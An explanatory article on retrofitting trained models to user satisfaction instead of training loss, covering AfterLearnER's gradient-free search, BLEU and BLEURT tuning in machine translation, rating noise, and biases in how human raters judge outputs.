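# Optimising a trained model for human satisfaction instead of its training loss

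## Training loss, user satisfaction and retrofitting

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which they run the model on example data, compute a number that grows with its errors, called the *training loss*, and change the weights step by step to reduce it. Users care about other things, such as whether a translation reads well or a generated picture is worth keeping, and a low training loss only partly ensures these. *Retrofitting* means adjusting a fully trained model without repeating its training. Developers can retrofit a model for many purposes. One is to increase user satisfaction, guided by users' ratings, choices and clicks.

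### Why gradient descent needs slopes

The *training loss* is the differentiable quantity that gradient descent minimised when the model was first trained. For a language model it measures how badly the model predicts text. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey of how developers tune language models to human feedback, write it as

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) · Σₓ Σₜ log π_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

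where θ stands for the weights, D for the collection of training texts, x for one text, and π_θ for the probability that the model assigns to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula follows from the aim of making the model's distribution over texts match that of the corpus. The gap between the two distributions, their Kullback–Leibler divergence, splits into a part that depends on the corpus alone, which no change of weights can affect, and a part that training can reduce, which the formula estimates from samples.

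Gradient descent lowers the loss using its derivative with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. These derivatives together form the gradient, and each step moves all the weights a short way against it, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for billions of weights in one backward pass through the model. In essence, it multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output by the slope of the output with respect to each weight. These products are all zero if the slope of the loss is zero, and they can't be computed if that slope doesn't exist.

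Developers therefore choose a training loss partly because it has usable slopes. The *satisfaction criterion* is what the model's users want from it, whether or not anyone has measured it, and nobody chose it for its mathematics. Chaudhari and colleagues call the gap between the two an objective mismatch, since the model learns the statistics of language while its user has a particular goal. Training directly on the user's goal would close the gap, but this is often impossible, for one of two reasons that are easy to confuse.

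### Criteria that change only in jumps

Some criteria have an exact formula whose slope is useless. In depth estimation, for example, a model uses a single photograph to estimate how far away things are. Suppose that an estimate fails if it is off by a factor of more than 1.25, and that two models each make one estimate for each of four images. Model A is off by a factor of 1.26 every time. Model B is exact on three images and off by a factor of 2.2 on the fourth. The excess error of an estimate is the factor it is off by minus 1, so an exact estimate has an excess error of zero.

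| | Error factors on the four images | Average excess error | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.26, 1.26, 1.26, 1.26 | 0.26 | 4 |
| Model B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 2.20 | 0.30 | 1 |

Model A has a lower average excess error than B, but it fails on every image, while B fails on far fewer. A developer who trained on average error would have kept A.

Counting failures during training would not help, because the count almost never responds to a small change. Suppose a small change to one weight improves an estimate from being off by a factor of 1.30 to 1.29. The excess error falls from 0.30 to 0.29, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow. The failure count stays at one until the factor crosses 1.25, then drops to zero. Its slope is zero everywhere except at that jump, where it is undefined. Videau, Zameshina and colleagues (2024) adjusted a real depth model against failure rates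 at factors of 1.25, 1.25² and 1.25³, and in *Evolutionary Retrofitting* they describe such criteria as "flat almost everywhere". The same is true of a test of whether a translated computer program gives the right output.

A developer can repair this kind of criterion by smoothing its sudden step into a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−20(r − 1.25))), where r is the error factor. An estimate off by 1.30 then counts as 0.73 of a failure and one off by 1.29 as 0.69, so even this small improvement lowers the score. Model B still comes out ahead, with a total of 1.02 against 2.20 for A. But the curve no longer matches the intended criterion. An estimate off by 1.24, which passes, now counts as 0.45 of a failure, and the curve is so flat at 2.2 that B's one bad image yields almost no slope. Videau and colleagues object to differentiable stand-ins because each adds a layer of approximation between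 the model and its goal. They also concede that where a reliable gradient exists, methods that ignore it cannot outperform methods that use it. The case for abandoning gradients here therefore depends on how poor the best available stand-in is.

### Verdicts that come without a formula

Smoothing does not help when there is no formula to smooth. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants funny replies. Nobody can write down the quantity that a funny reply maximises. A person can still rate the reply, perhaps at 7 out of 10, but backpropagation cannot pass through a person, so the rating comes with no information about how it would have changed had one word been more likely or one pixel brighter. This problem remains even if the rating varies smoothly with the output and is not flat.

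In principle, a developer could estimate the missing slopes by changing each weight slightly, one at a time, and asking for a new rating. With a billion weights, a single step of gradient descent would take a billion more ratings, nearly all of them identical to the first, because no rater can see the effect of so small a change. Many human verdicts both lack a formula and change in jumps, as when a rater may only answer "good" or "bad".

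One workaround is to collect examples of, say, good summaries and train the model to imitate them using an ordinary training loss, a practice called supervised fine-tuning. Nobody then has to define a good summary, but the loss measures only similarity to the examples, not what made readers like them. Another workaround is to fit a *rating predictor* to human judgements and use its scores in their place. If the predictor is a neural network, it has slopes that training can follow. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups and gives every input in a group the same score, so it is flat within each group, but the computer can still query it repeatedly without asking people for more ratings.

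The remaining way is to do without the gradient. *Black-box optimisation* is search that uses only the scores or rankings of candidates, where a *candidate* is one setting of the numbers being adjusted, together with the model or output it produces. If one candidate scores 7 and another 5, a black-box method can use those scores without the reasons or formula behind them, so human verdicts can be optimised directly. Such methods generally cope badly with large numbers of parameters, and a modern model has far too many weights for most of them. Retrofitting makes them usable by adjusting very few numbers.

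### From word vectors to AfterLearnER

In engineering, retrofitting means adding new technology to an old system. In computational linguistics, the term goes back to *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* (Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues, 2015). A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a program learns it from the contexts in which the word occurs across a large body of text. Vectors learned this way leave out relations between words that reference works such as WordNet record explicitly. Faruqui and colleagues used these relations, rather than users' opinions, to adjust the vectors after training, without changing the training itself. The adjustment moved linked words closer together while preserving most of the information from the text.

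Videau and colleagues, at Meta AI and several French research institutions, extended the idea to trained models of any kind. Their method, AfterLearnER (After Learning Evolutionary Retrofitting), can adjust much more than word vectors. It typically uses only a few dozen to a few hundred numbers as feedback, whereas the earlier work used entire lexicons. They released the paper in 2024 and revised it in November 2025. The computer science bibliography dblp now lists it as a 45-page journal article, article 2 in the March 2026 issue of *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization* (Volume 6).

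Anyone who uses AfterLearnER has to decide what to adjust, what to score and how to search. The *adjustable parameters* are the small set of weights, constants or inputs that retrofitting may change. The *retrofitting objective* is the number that retrofitting is meant to improve. It need not resemble the training loss, and the AfterLearnER paper distinguishes the two by calling the objective the aleph-loss, after the Hebrew letter it uses as the symbol. When satisfaction is the goal, developers build this number from human judgements. To search, developers pick a black-box method such as an *evolution strategy*, which perturbs the parameters at random and moves towards the perturbations that scored well.

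One of the paper's experiments, on a speech synthesiser, shows how little a retrofit may involve. Earlier programmers had set two constants by hand in the synthesiser's code, one governing how the program generated sound and the other how strongly it removed noise. Videau and colleagues made these constants the adjustable parameters. They used the word error rate as the objective, which compares an automatic transcript of the synthetic speech with the correct text. The search program repeatedly proposed a pair of constants and received one error rate for the whole set of recordings, then returned the best pair it had found when its budget ran out. This required no gradients, whereas gradient training would have needed a loss value and a gradient for each data point. A single number per candidate carries little information, but people can supply such a number after looking over a system's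 work as a whole.

Several older practices resemble retrofitting. In hyperparameter tuning, developers also search over a few settings, such as the size of the network, without using gradients, but they must train the model afresh to test each choice. Fine-tuning, like retrofitting, starts from a finished model, and it usually adapts the model to a new task by running more gradient descent on a smaller dataset. Test-time adaptation is the closest to retrofitting in scale because it changes only a few parameters of the finished model. It adjusts them in response to the data the model receives in use, following the gradient of a differentiable quantity, typically the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Because fine-tuning and test-time adaptation both follow gradients, neither can, in its usual form, use a bare human verdict as its objective. Hyperparameter tuning could, but it would require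 a complete training run for every candidate shown to the raters.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known way of fitting language models to what people want, is retrofitting in the broad sense. Developers fit a rating predictor, which they call a reward model, to human judgements, then adjust an already trained model until its outputs score well. Unlike AfterLearnER, this method commonly uses tens of thousands of judgements or more and changes a large share of the weights by *policy gradient*, which raises the probability of well-scored outputs and needs the gradient of the model but not of the score.

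Both approaches substitute a measured number for what users want. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that using a rating predictor assumes that a user's goal can be expressed as a numerical score and that a model can learn to approximate that score. Even a criterion with an exact formula can leave out something that matters. In the depth example, the failure count would be the same if Model B's one bad estimate were off by a factor of 22 instead of 2.2, but a person relying on that estimate to avoid obstacles would notice the difference. A search that lowers the count but introduces rare, enormous errors improves its objective while serving the user poorly. This is an example of *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a measured objective so far that the satisfaction criterion stops improving or falls.

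### Changing the model once or steering it for one user

AfterLearnER has two modes, which differ in who benefits from the feedback. In offline mode, the developer runs the search before release, fixes the adjustable parameters at the best values found, and ships the changed model to everyone. The speech synthesiser was tuned this way, and changing its two constants does not increase the computation needed to run it.

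In online mode, the search runs while somebody is using the model and steers the output for that person. The adjustable parameters are then usually part of the input. The kind of image generator that Videau and colleagues used turns a block of random numbers, the latent variable, into a picture that fits the user's text. A different block gives a different picture from the same weights. In one trial, they asked for a portrait of a young woman with coloured hair. When the user picked the red-haired women in the first batch, most of the women in the next batch had red hair. When the user picked blue instead, all the women in the next batch had blue hair. No single offline change to the generator could have satisfied both preferences, and neither session changed the weights.

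Videau and colleagues do not always use the labels "online" and "offline" consistently. For a generator of cat pictures, they collected 200 verdicts of "good" or "bad" in advance, fitted a decision tree to them, and used the tree to find a better latent variable for each new picture. They classify the experiment as online because the search happens as the generator produces a picture, but they also describe the result as an offline improvement of the model. For viewers, it works like an offline retrofit, because the same 200 verdicts are used to select every picture and viewers' own reactions don't change what appears next.

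## Deciding whether the training loss is the wrong target

Retrofitting a model against human judgements makes sense only if the training loss is a poor guide to what users want. If users become more satisfied as the loss falls, ordinary training already serves them. Videau and colleagues object to the error introduced by replacing the real criterion with a differentiable stand-in. Scoring the real criterion avoids this error if a computer can evaluate it exactly, as it can a count of failures. The advantage is less clear for satisfaction, because developers can only estimate it by asking some of the users, whose answers vary by chance, and a stand-in doesn't have this noise.

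### Stand-in error against rating noise

Suppose that candidate A would satisfy 60% of all users and candidate B 65%. A developer asks n randomly chosen users about A and another n about B, then keeps whichever candidate satisfied more of them. The chance of keeping B is approximately

P = Φ( (q − p)·√n / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) )

where p is 0.60, q is 0.65, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. With 50 ratings each, the measured difference has a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, almost twice the true difference, and the developer keeps the better candidate about 70% of the time. With 400 ratings each, the standard deviation falls to 3.4 points and the chance rises to about 93%. Much depends on how far apart the candidates are:

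| Ratings per candidate | 60% against 62% | 60% against 65% | 60% against 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 70% | 85% |
| 100 | 61% | 77% | 93% |
| 200 | 66% | 85% | 98% |
| 400 | 72% | 93% | over 99% |

A stand-in that orders pairs like A and B correctly 70% of the time is therefore about as informative as 50 ratings per candidate, and one that is right 90% of the time is about as informative as 300. Collecting 50 ratings for each candidate in a search over 300 would take 15,000 ratings, while the stand-in needs only computing time.

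Collecting more human ratings reduces the noise in them, but scoring more answers with a formula that stands in for those ratings doesn't correct the formula's error. If the formula scores long answers too highly, a search guided by it will drift towards long answers.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured bias and noise in evaluations of systems that generate text. They describe human scores as unbiased but noisy, and automatic metrics as biased but steady. The metric BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems, it disagreed with the human ranking 14% of the time. ROUGE, a similar measure for summaries, disagreed on 30% of 136 pairs of summarisation systems. Nearly all of this error came from bias, so running the metrics on more text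 would barely have helped. They estimated that a new round of human evaluation would have disagreed with the human ranking on only about 7% of pairs.

For translation, however, some metrics were still more accurate than human raters at comparing two systems when the raters gave few judgements or the systems were close in quality. Wei and Jia describe a 2020 evaluation campaign in which human raters disagreed with most metrics about which of two translation systems was better, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics. Even an annotator who gave every output its exact average human score would need to score a prohibitive number of outputs to separate two nearly equal systems, because quality varies from one output to the next.

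Retrofitting runs into this problem because a search often compares candidates of similar quality. Noisy ratings can still guide the search, since errors in separate comparisons partly cancel over many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tuned a translation system on artificial ratings, which they made skewed, coarse and highly variable to imitate real raters. They found their method robust to all three. The experiment is better evidence about random error than about real people, whose disagreements are not all random.

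### Translation systems tuned on BLEU

Researchers in machine translation have been tuning systems on something other than the training loss for more than twenty years. Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov (2017), in *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score*, call the underlying problem loss-evaluation mismatch. The usual alternative to the training loss was BLEU, which they write as

BLEU = BP · exp( Σₙ wₙ log pₙ )

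where pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The sum normally runs from n = 1 to 4 with equal weights. BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference.

BLEU has no usable gradient with respect to the words of a translation. It is also an imperfect measure of quality, so a system tuned on it can improve its score without improving its translations. If the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal", the translation "the committee approved the proposal" reverses the meaning but matches four of five words and two of four word pairs. The translation "the panel turned down the plan" keeps the meaning but matches only two of six words, both "the", and no word pairs.

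Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a way to tune translation systems directly on an error measure. The systems of the time ranked possible translations by a weighted sum of features, and his method set the weights. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe how the procedure calculates the exact error for every value of a weight. Suppose that translation A of a sentence scores 1 + 2λ and translation B scores 3 + λ, where λ is one of the weights. B ranks first when λ is below 2, and A ranks first when it is above 2. If A contains one error and B three, the error count for this sentence is three up to λ = 2 and one beyond it. The error count has zero slope on both sides of the jump, but the program can calculate where the jump lies. It adds up these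 step functions over all sentences, picks a value of λ where the total is lowest, then moves on to another weight.

Even this method was approximate, because it usually worked from a saved list of candidate translations, and new weights might favour a translation that wasn't on the list. Chung and Galley, in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, removed the approximation by running the translation program inside the search. This let them minimise the true error rate and tune settings outside the weighted sum. AfterLearnER does something similar with its speech synthesiser, running the finished system at each setting the search tries.

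Neural translation systems have far too many weights for Och's procedure. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the next stage to several groups, including Ranzato and colleagues, who in 2016 named one part of the mismatch "exposure bias". During training, a model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Ranzato and colleagues instead trained on whole sequences, letting the model write a complete output, scoring it with a metric and using a policy gradient:

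∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is the source sentence, y the translation that the model wrote and R(y) its score, which only multiplies the model's gradient.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that refining an English–French system by reinforcement learning on a BLEU-like score raised the BLEU of a combination of eight models by 0.81, to 41.16. But when people rated translations of 500 examples side by side, the refinement barely changed their ratings. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what the raters valued.

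The first two reasons are hard to dismiss. By the calculation above, if the raters had given 500 yes-or-no verdicts per system and the refinement had raised satisfaction from 60% to 62%, the refined system would have scored higher only about 74% of the time. Google's raters gave graded scores to the same sentences for every system, so that figure does not apply exactly, but the test could have missed a small gain. The result is therefore weak evidence that tuning on BLEU is useless, though it does show that a higher BLEU score does not guarantee a visible improvement.

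In 2017, Paulus and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to summarisation, where the usual metric was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Gehrmann reports that models tuned on such measures could produce text that scored well but was not fluent. Some researchers responded by mixing the ordinary training loss back into the objective, which suggests that the training loss had been keeping the text readable.

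Human judgement and BLEU can also move in opposite directions. *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019) describes a model that corrects the output of existing translation systems. Its corrections raised quality in all human evaluations, but BLEU fell on some test sets. A developer who used BLEU to judge the corrections could have rejected a real improvement.

Optimising a metric directly can also introduce noise that does more harm than the error it removes. Zhukov and colleagues trained a translation model on the ordinary loss for 20 passes through the data, then continued for 5 more passes with the same loss, a policy gradient on BLEU, or a differentiable formula designed to approximate BLEU from below. On a German–English dataset, the average BLEU scores over eight runs were 26.60, 27.16 and 27.83 respectively. The approximation beat the policy gradient even though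 the policy gradient was meant to raise BLEU itself, most likely because the policy gradient relies on noisy samples. The approximation's advantage shrank when the system considered five possible translations at a time, and in that setting it did slightly worse than the ordinary loss on a larger dataset, at 19.03 against 19.23.

### Replacing BLEU with a predictor of human scores

If BLEU failed because it measures the wrong thing, an objective closer to human judgement should do better. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) tested this with BLEURT, a rating predictor fitted to human scores of translations. Among the original model's four highest-ranked translations of a sentence, the model's probabilities had almost no correlation with either BLEU or BLEURT. Another objective could therefore change which translation ranked first.

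Shu and colleagues had the trained model produce ten translations of each sentence, scored them with the chosen metric, and adjusted the weights to widen the gap between the model's preference for the best and for the worst. They tuned one copy of each model on a smoothed version of BLEU and another on BLEURT:

| Language pair | BLEU: original | BLEU: BLEU-tuned | BLEU: BLEURT-tuned | BLEURT: original | BLEURT: BLEU-tuned | BLEURT: BLEURT-tuned |
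|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Tuning on BLEURT raised BLEURT everywhere, while BLEU fell for three of the four pairs, by eight points for Japanese. To find out which metric to believe, Shu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese. For each language and each pair of models, three workers judged each of 50 sentences on adequacy (whether the meaning was right), fluency and coverage (whether anything was missing). The workers compared the translations with a reference and did not need to know the source language. The combined percentages of wins and losses, leaving out ties,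 were:

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-tuned against original | 24 to 22 | 21 to 21 | 23 to 17 |
| BLEU-tuned against original | 26 to 16 | 21 to 17 | 22 to 16 |
| BLEURT-tuned against BLEU-tuned | 27 to 23 | 23 to 23 | 25 to 22 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that tuning on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage, but their results support this only weakly. The BLEURT-tuned models' largest advantage over the originals was on coverage, where they won 23% of comparisons and lost 17%. That is about 35 sentences against 25, and two equally good models would differ by that much in roughly a quarter of such tests. Measured by wins minus losses against the originals, the BLEU-tuned models did at least as well as the BLEURT-tuned ones on all three criteria. For Japanese, where tuning on BLEURT had changed the translations most, the BLEURT-tuned model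 lost slightly more adequacy comparisons than it won.

Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than the original, 10 about the same and 5 worse. This is better evidence that the higher BLEURT scores reflected real improvements, although they were assessing their own method. They also found that replacing one rare surname with another could change a translation's BLEURT score considerably without changing its quality. A search that pushed BLEURT further could therefore raise the score without improving the translation.

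Raising BLEU scores often failed to improve the text, which is good evidence that a new objective has to be closer to people's judgement than the old one. A closer objective may still not be enough, because noise in the optimisation and flaws in the predictor can cancel the gain.

How well a stand-in matches human judgement also depends on the task. In more recent comparisons, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs of translations. It picked the translation that people had rated higher in 86% of pairs from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. From Chinese into English, its accuracy was 59%, against 77% for GPT-4o. If those pairs resembled candidates A and B above, an accuracy of 59% would be equivalent to about 10 ratings per candidate, and 86% to about 220.

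Stand-ins for human judgment need to be checked against people even when they agree with each other, because they can share the same bias. When Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among human raters. Yet both models predicted the human verdicts less accurately than an older model trained specifically for the task.

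### A depth model tuned on its exact criterion

AfterLearnER's depth-estimation experiment has no rating noise, so it is a cleaner test of whether scoring the real criterion works. Videau and colleagues tried to improve the small version of MiDaS, a depth-estimation network that also comes in hybrid and large versions. They treated the large version's estimates as correct and used no human ratings or measurements of the true distances.

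They adjusted a multiplier and an offset for each of the input image's three colour channels, six numbers in total. These numbers rescale the image before the network processes it, so adjusting them affects everything the network computes without changing its other weights. The objective was the failure rate at an error factor of 1.25, 1.25² (about 1.56) or 1.25³ (about 1.95).

As with the speech synthesiser, the search program received a single score for each setting it tried, here the small model's failure rate over 300 photographs. Each run had a budget of 50 scores. After several independent runs, Videau and colleagues kept the setting with the lowest failure rate and tested it on 500 different photographs. (The description of the experiment gives 50 scores per run, but the paper's list of settings gives 300, which is the total for six runs of 50.)

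The retrofitted small model consistently had lower failure rates than the original on the new photographs, and it sometimes beat the hybrid model, in one case after six runs. Videau and colleagues graph these results but do not tabulate the rates. Even random search, which tries settings without learning from earlier scores, improved the results. When they optimised for the loosest threshold, 1.25³, using at most 20 random settings, failure rates fell at all three thresholds. Ten runs of 50 took 12 hours on 10 graphics processors, and the adjusted model needs no more computation to run than the original.

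The experiment shows that a few hundred scores can improve a finished model on a criterion whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Videau and colleagues compared the result only with the unadjusted models, so the experiment does not show that this works better than using a differentiable substitute for the criterion. Because there were only six parameters and every image had a reference estimate, a developer could also have smoothed the threshold and used its gradient.

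Videau and colleagues suggest that human raters could supply the 300 scores instead. Each score summarises 300 depth estimates, so inspecting all of them for 300 settings would mean looking at 90,000 images. A rater could give an overall impression from a sample, but the scores would then be inexact, and the noise could hide small differences between settings.

### Comparing checkpoints before changing the objective

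A developer can find out whether the training loss is the wrong target before building any search. Training normally leaves behind several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages. The developer computes each checkpoint's loss on text that the model has not trained on, shows users outputs from all of them for the same inputs without revealing which is which, and compares the two rankings. Suppose that 400 users rate each of six checkpoints:

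| Checkpoint | Loss | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.31 | 52% |
| B | 2.24 | 58% |
| C | 2.19 | 61% |
| D | 2.15 | 66% |
| E | 2.12 | 63% |
| F | 2.10 | 60% |

Loss and rating put 11 of the 15 possible pairs of checkpoints in the same order, but nine of those 11 pairs include at least one of the two weakest checkpoints. Among the four checkpoints with the lowest loss, only two of six pairs agree. Shu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2019 translation competition, where the correlation of almost all automatic metrics with human judgement dropped to zero or below when researchers considered only the top few systems. A developer should therefore compare the rankings by loss and by rating among models about as good as the one to be improved.

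The ratings are noisy too. With 400 ratings per checkpoint, a measured difference has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so D's 3-point lead over E means little, and its 6-point lead over F is suggestive but not conclusive. The developer should collect new ratings for D and F. With 1,600 ratings each, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.7 points, and a true difference of 6 points would be easy to detect. If D stays ahead, the simplest remedy is to release D instead of F, which requires no retrofitting.

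The developer can also use these ratings to test other objectives, by scoring the checkpoints with a failure count, an existing metric or a rating predictor and seeing which ranks the best checkpoints most like people do. The test is more useful if it includes a few models made by randomly changing the parameters that the retrofit would adjust, since these may differ from one another in ways that successive checkpoints don't. If users can't tell any of these variants apart, a search over the same parameters is unlikely to find a model they like much better, whatever its objective.

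### When ordinary fine-tuning is the better choice

Further gradient descent on a differentiable loss is likely to be the better choice in these cases:

- Ratings keep improving as the loss falls, even among the best checkpoints. More training or better data should then help users directly.
- The model lacks a skill or knowledge that users want, and good examples are available. Videau and colleagues say that their method adds to a trained model and cannot replace training. Their game-playing program, for instance, improved only from an already excellent starting point.
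- The change requires adjusting many weights. Videau and colleagues consider parameters in the thousands manageable for black-box search, but they recommend as few as possible.
- A differentiable stand-in orders good candidates much as people do. Its clean slope may then be worth more than direct but noisy scores, as in the BLEU experiment by Zhukov and colleagues.
- The developer can't collect enough ratings to separate the candidates that a search would compare.

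A developer may also be able to repair the training loss and still train with gradients. Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) observe in *EMO* that the usual loss treats every wrong token as equally wrong. Suppose the next word in a text is "glad" and two models each give it a probability of 0.6. One gives the remaining 0.4 to "happy" and the other gives it to "galaxy", but both have a loss of 0.51. *EMO* adds a term that multiplies each token's probability by its distance in meaning from the correct token. If "happy" is at distance 0.1 and "galaxy" at 0.9, the added term is 0.04 for the first model and 0.36 for the second.

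This term is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. After fine-tuning on 25,000 sentences, Ren and colleagues report an average improvement of 4 points across eight language-understanding datasets. In a separate open-ended writing test, their models came 6.2 points closer to human text on an automatic similarity measure. Neither test measured whether users preferred the result, so a developer would still need people to rate the old and new models.

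## Collecting ratings and turning them into one number

A search needs one number for each candidate, but people usually judge one output at a time, and they disagree. To turn their answers into that number, a developer has to decide who rates, what to ask them, what to show them, which scale to offer and how to combine the answers. Each decision can change which candidate scores highest, even if nobody's opinion changes.

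*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text-generating models, treats a judgement as a function h that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns some feedback, such as a score. If R raters each score a candidate's outputs for N inputs, the simplest retrofitting objective is the average

J(c) = (1/(N·R)) · Σₓ Σᵣ hᵣ(x, c(x))

where c(x) is the output of candidate c for input x. The subscript on h matters, because the survey warns that a single function may not capture how much people's opinions vary.

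### Raters who are not the users

The people who rate a model are often not the people who use it. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge translations from German. Such raters notice when a smooth English sentence gets the German wrong. Somebody who needs the translation usually can't read the original and may be happy with the same sentence until they act on it, so the students are a better guide to what users want than users' first impressions. For other tasks, users can judge better than raters. A paid rater can judge whether a recipe is clear, but only somebody who cooks it finds out whether it works.

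Asking real users does not guarantee good data. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier online retail project in which a translation system failed to learn from 148,000 five-star ratings from users for about 70,000 translated product titles. The researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Paid raters can also be careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people working under time pressure may judge by superficial features.

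Ratings collected for one product may not suit another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several public collections of human judgements. Raters in the other collections favoured polite answers, but those in chatbot arenas, where visitors compare the answers of different models, did not. Over 60% of the texts in the arena data had structured formatting, such as headings and lists, compared with under 30% in PRISM, a collection that focuses on values and controversial topics. The comparison therefore can't separate the raters' tastes from the nature of the tasks, but a developer who reuses old ratings gets a model that is influenced by both.

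### Questions that are too broad or too narrow

The question "How good is this answer?" covers everything a user might care about, but each rater has to decide what counts. More specific words don't always help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that raters with the same values can still interpret "helpful" or "harmless" differently.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which errors affect people's answers to a broad question about quality. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it contained a factual error or refused a reasonable request. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while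 factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect.

Splitting the broad question into narrow ones helps only partly, because a rater's general impression of a response affects their answers to the narrow questions. To check for this, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such a response should be off topic but no less factual than usual, yet raters also marked it down for factual errors.

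The developer must also decide how much weight each narrow question gets. Weights chosen to best reproduce the overall scores would give factual errors too little weight, because raters neglect them when giving those scores. A simple alternative is to set a limit, such as by rejecting any candidate that makes more factual errors than the original model, however high its overall score.

A question can also be so narrow that it misses most of what users want. Videau and colleagues tested an image generator on the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" and asked raters whether the crop was of top quality and included the entire astronaut and horse. A well-framed image could pass even if the horse had five legs. The paper's "satisfaction rate" is the share of images that pass, so it measures satisfaction only with the framing.

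Raters tend to agree more on narrow questions, so a developer who chooses questions by agreement may drop the one closest to user satisfaction. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters compared texts that imitated a person's writing style. Their agreement ratio was 0.779 on which text answered the prompt better and 0.641 on which matched the style better. It was low on which text would be most useful, the closest of the three questions to user satisfaction.

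Another idea is to ask users which qualities matter to them, then weight the questions accordingly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM data to test whether people's stated priorities match their ratings. In late 2023, 1,396 participants said how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Participants who prioritised a quality favoured models that other people perceived as strong on it, but they didn't favour answers whose text scored higher on an automatic measure of that quality.

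Specific requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Developers may therefore learn more from a comment box than from a survey about values.

### Confidence, length and layout

Raters respond to how an answer sounds as well as to what it contains. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

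Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Good answers may simply sound more confident, so this alone doesn't show that raters reward confidence. The missed errors are stronger evidence, although the researchers testing the theory also checked the answers themselves. A search guided by such ratings could raise a model's score by making it sound more confident when it is wrong.

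The evidence on length is mixed. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and found that length, formatting and refusal language were associated with ratings at least as strongly as their automatic measures of the surveyed qualities were. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers in the data it examined averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no discernible difference in length between the answers its raters preferred and those they rejected. Raters who favour long answers aren't necessarily biased, because the extra text may be useful. Developers need to check the effect of length in their own ratings.

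Ratings of longer outputs also tend to be noisier. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six properties of texts that human coders had labelled, and length was the only one with a statistically significant link to disagreement among the coders. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read two answers before choosing between them. Re-reading was associated with agreement between raters, and longer reading paths that looped back with disagreement. Records of how people read might eventually help distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who hold a different opinion.

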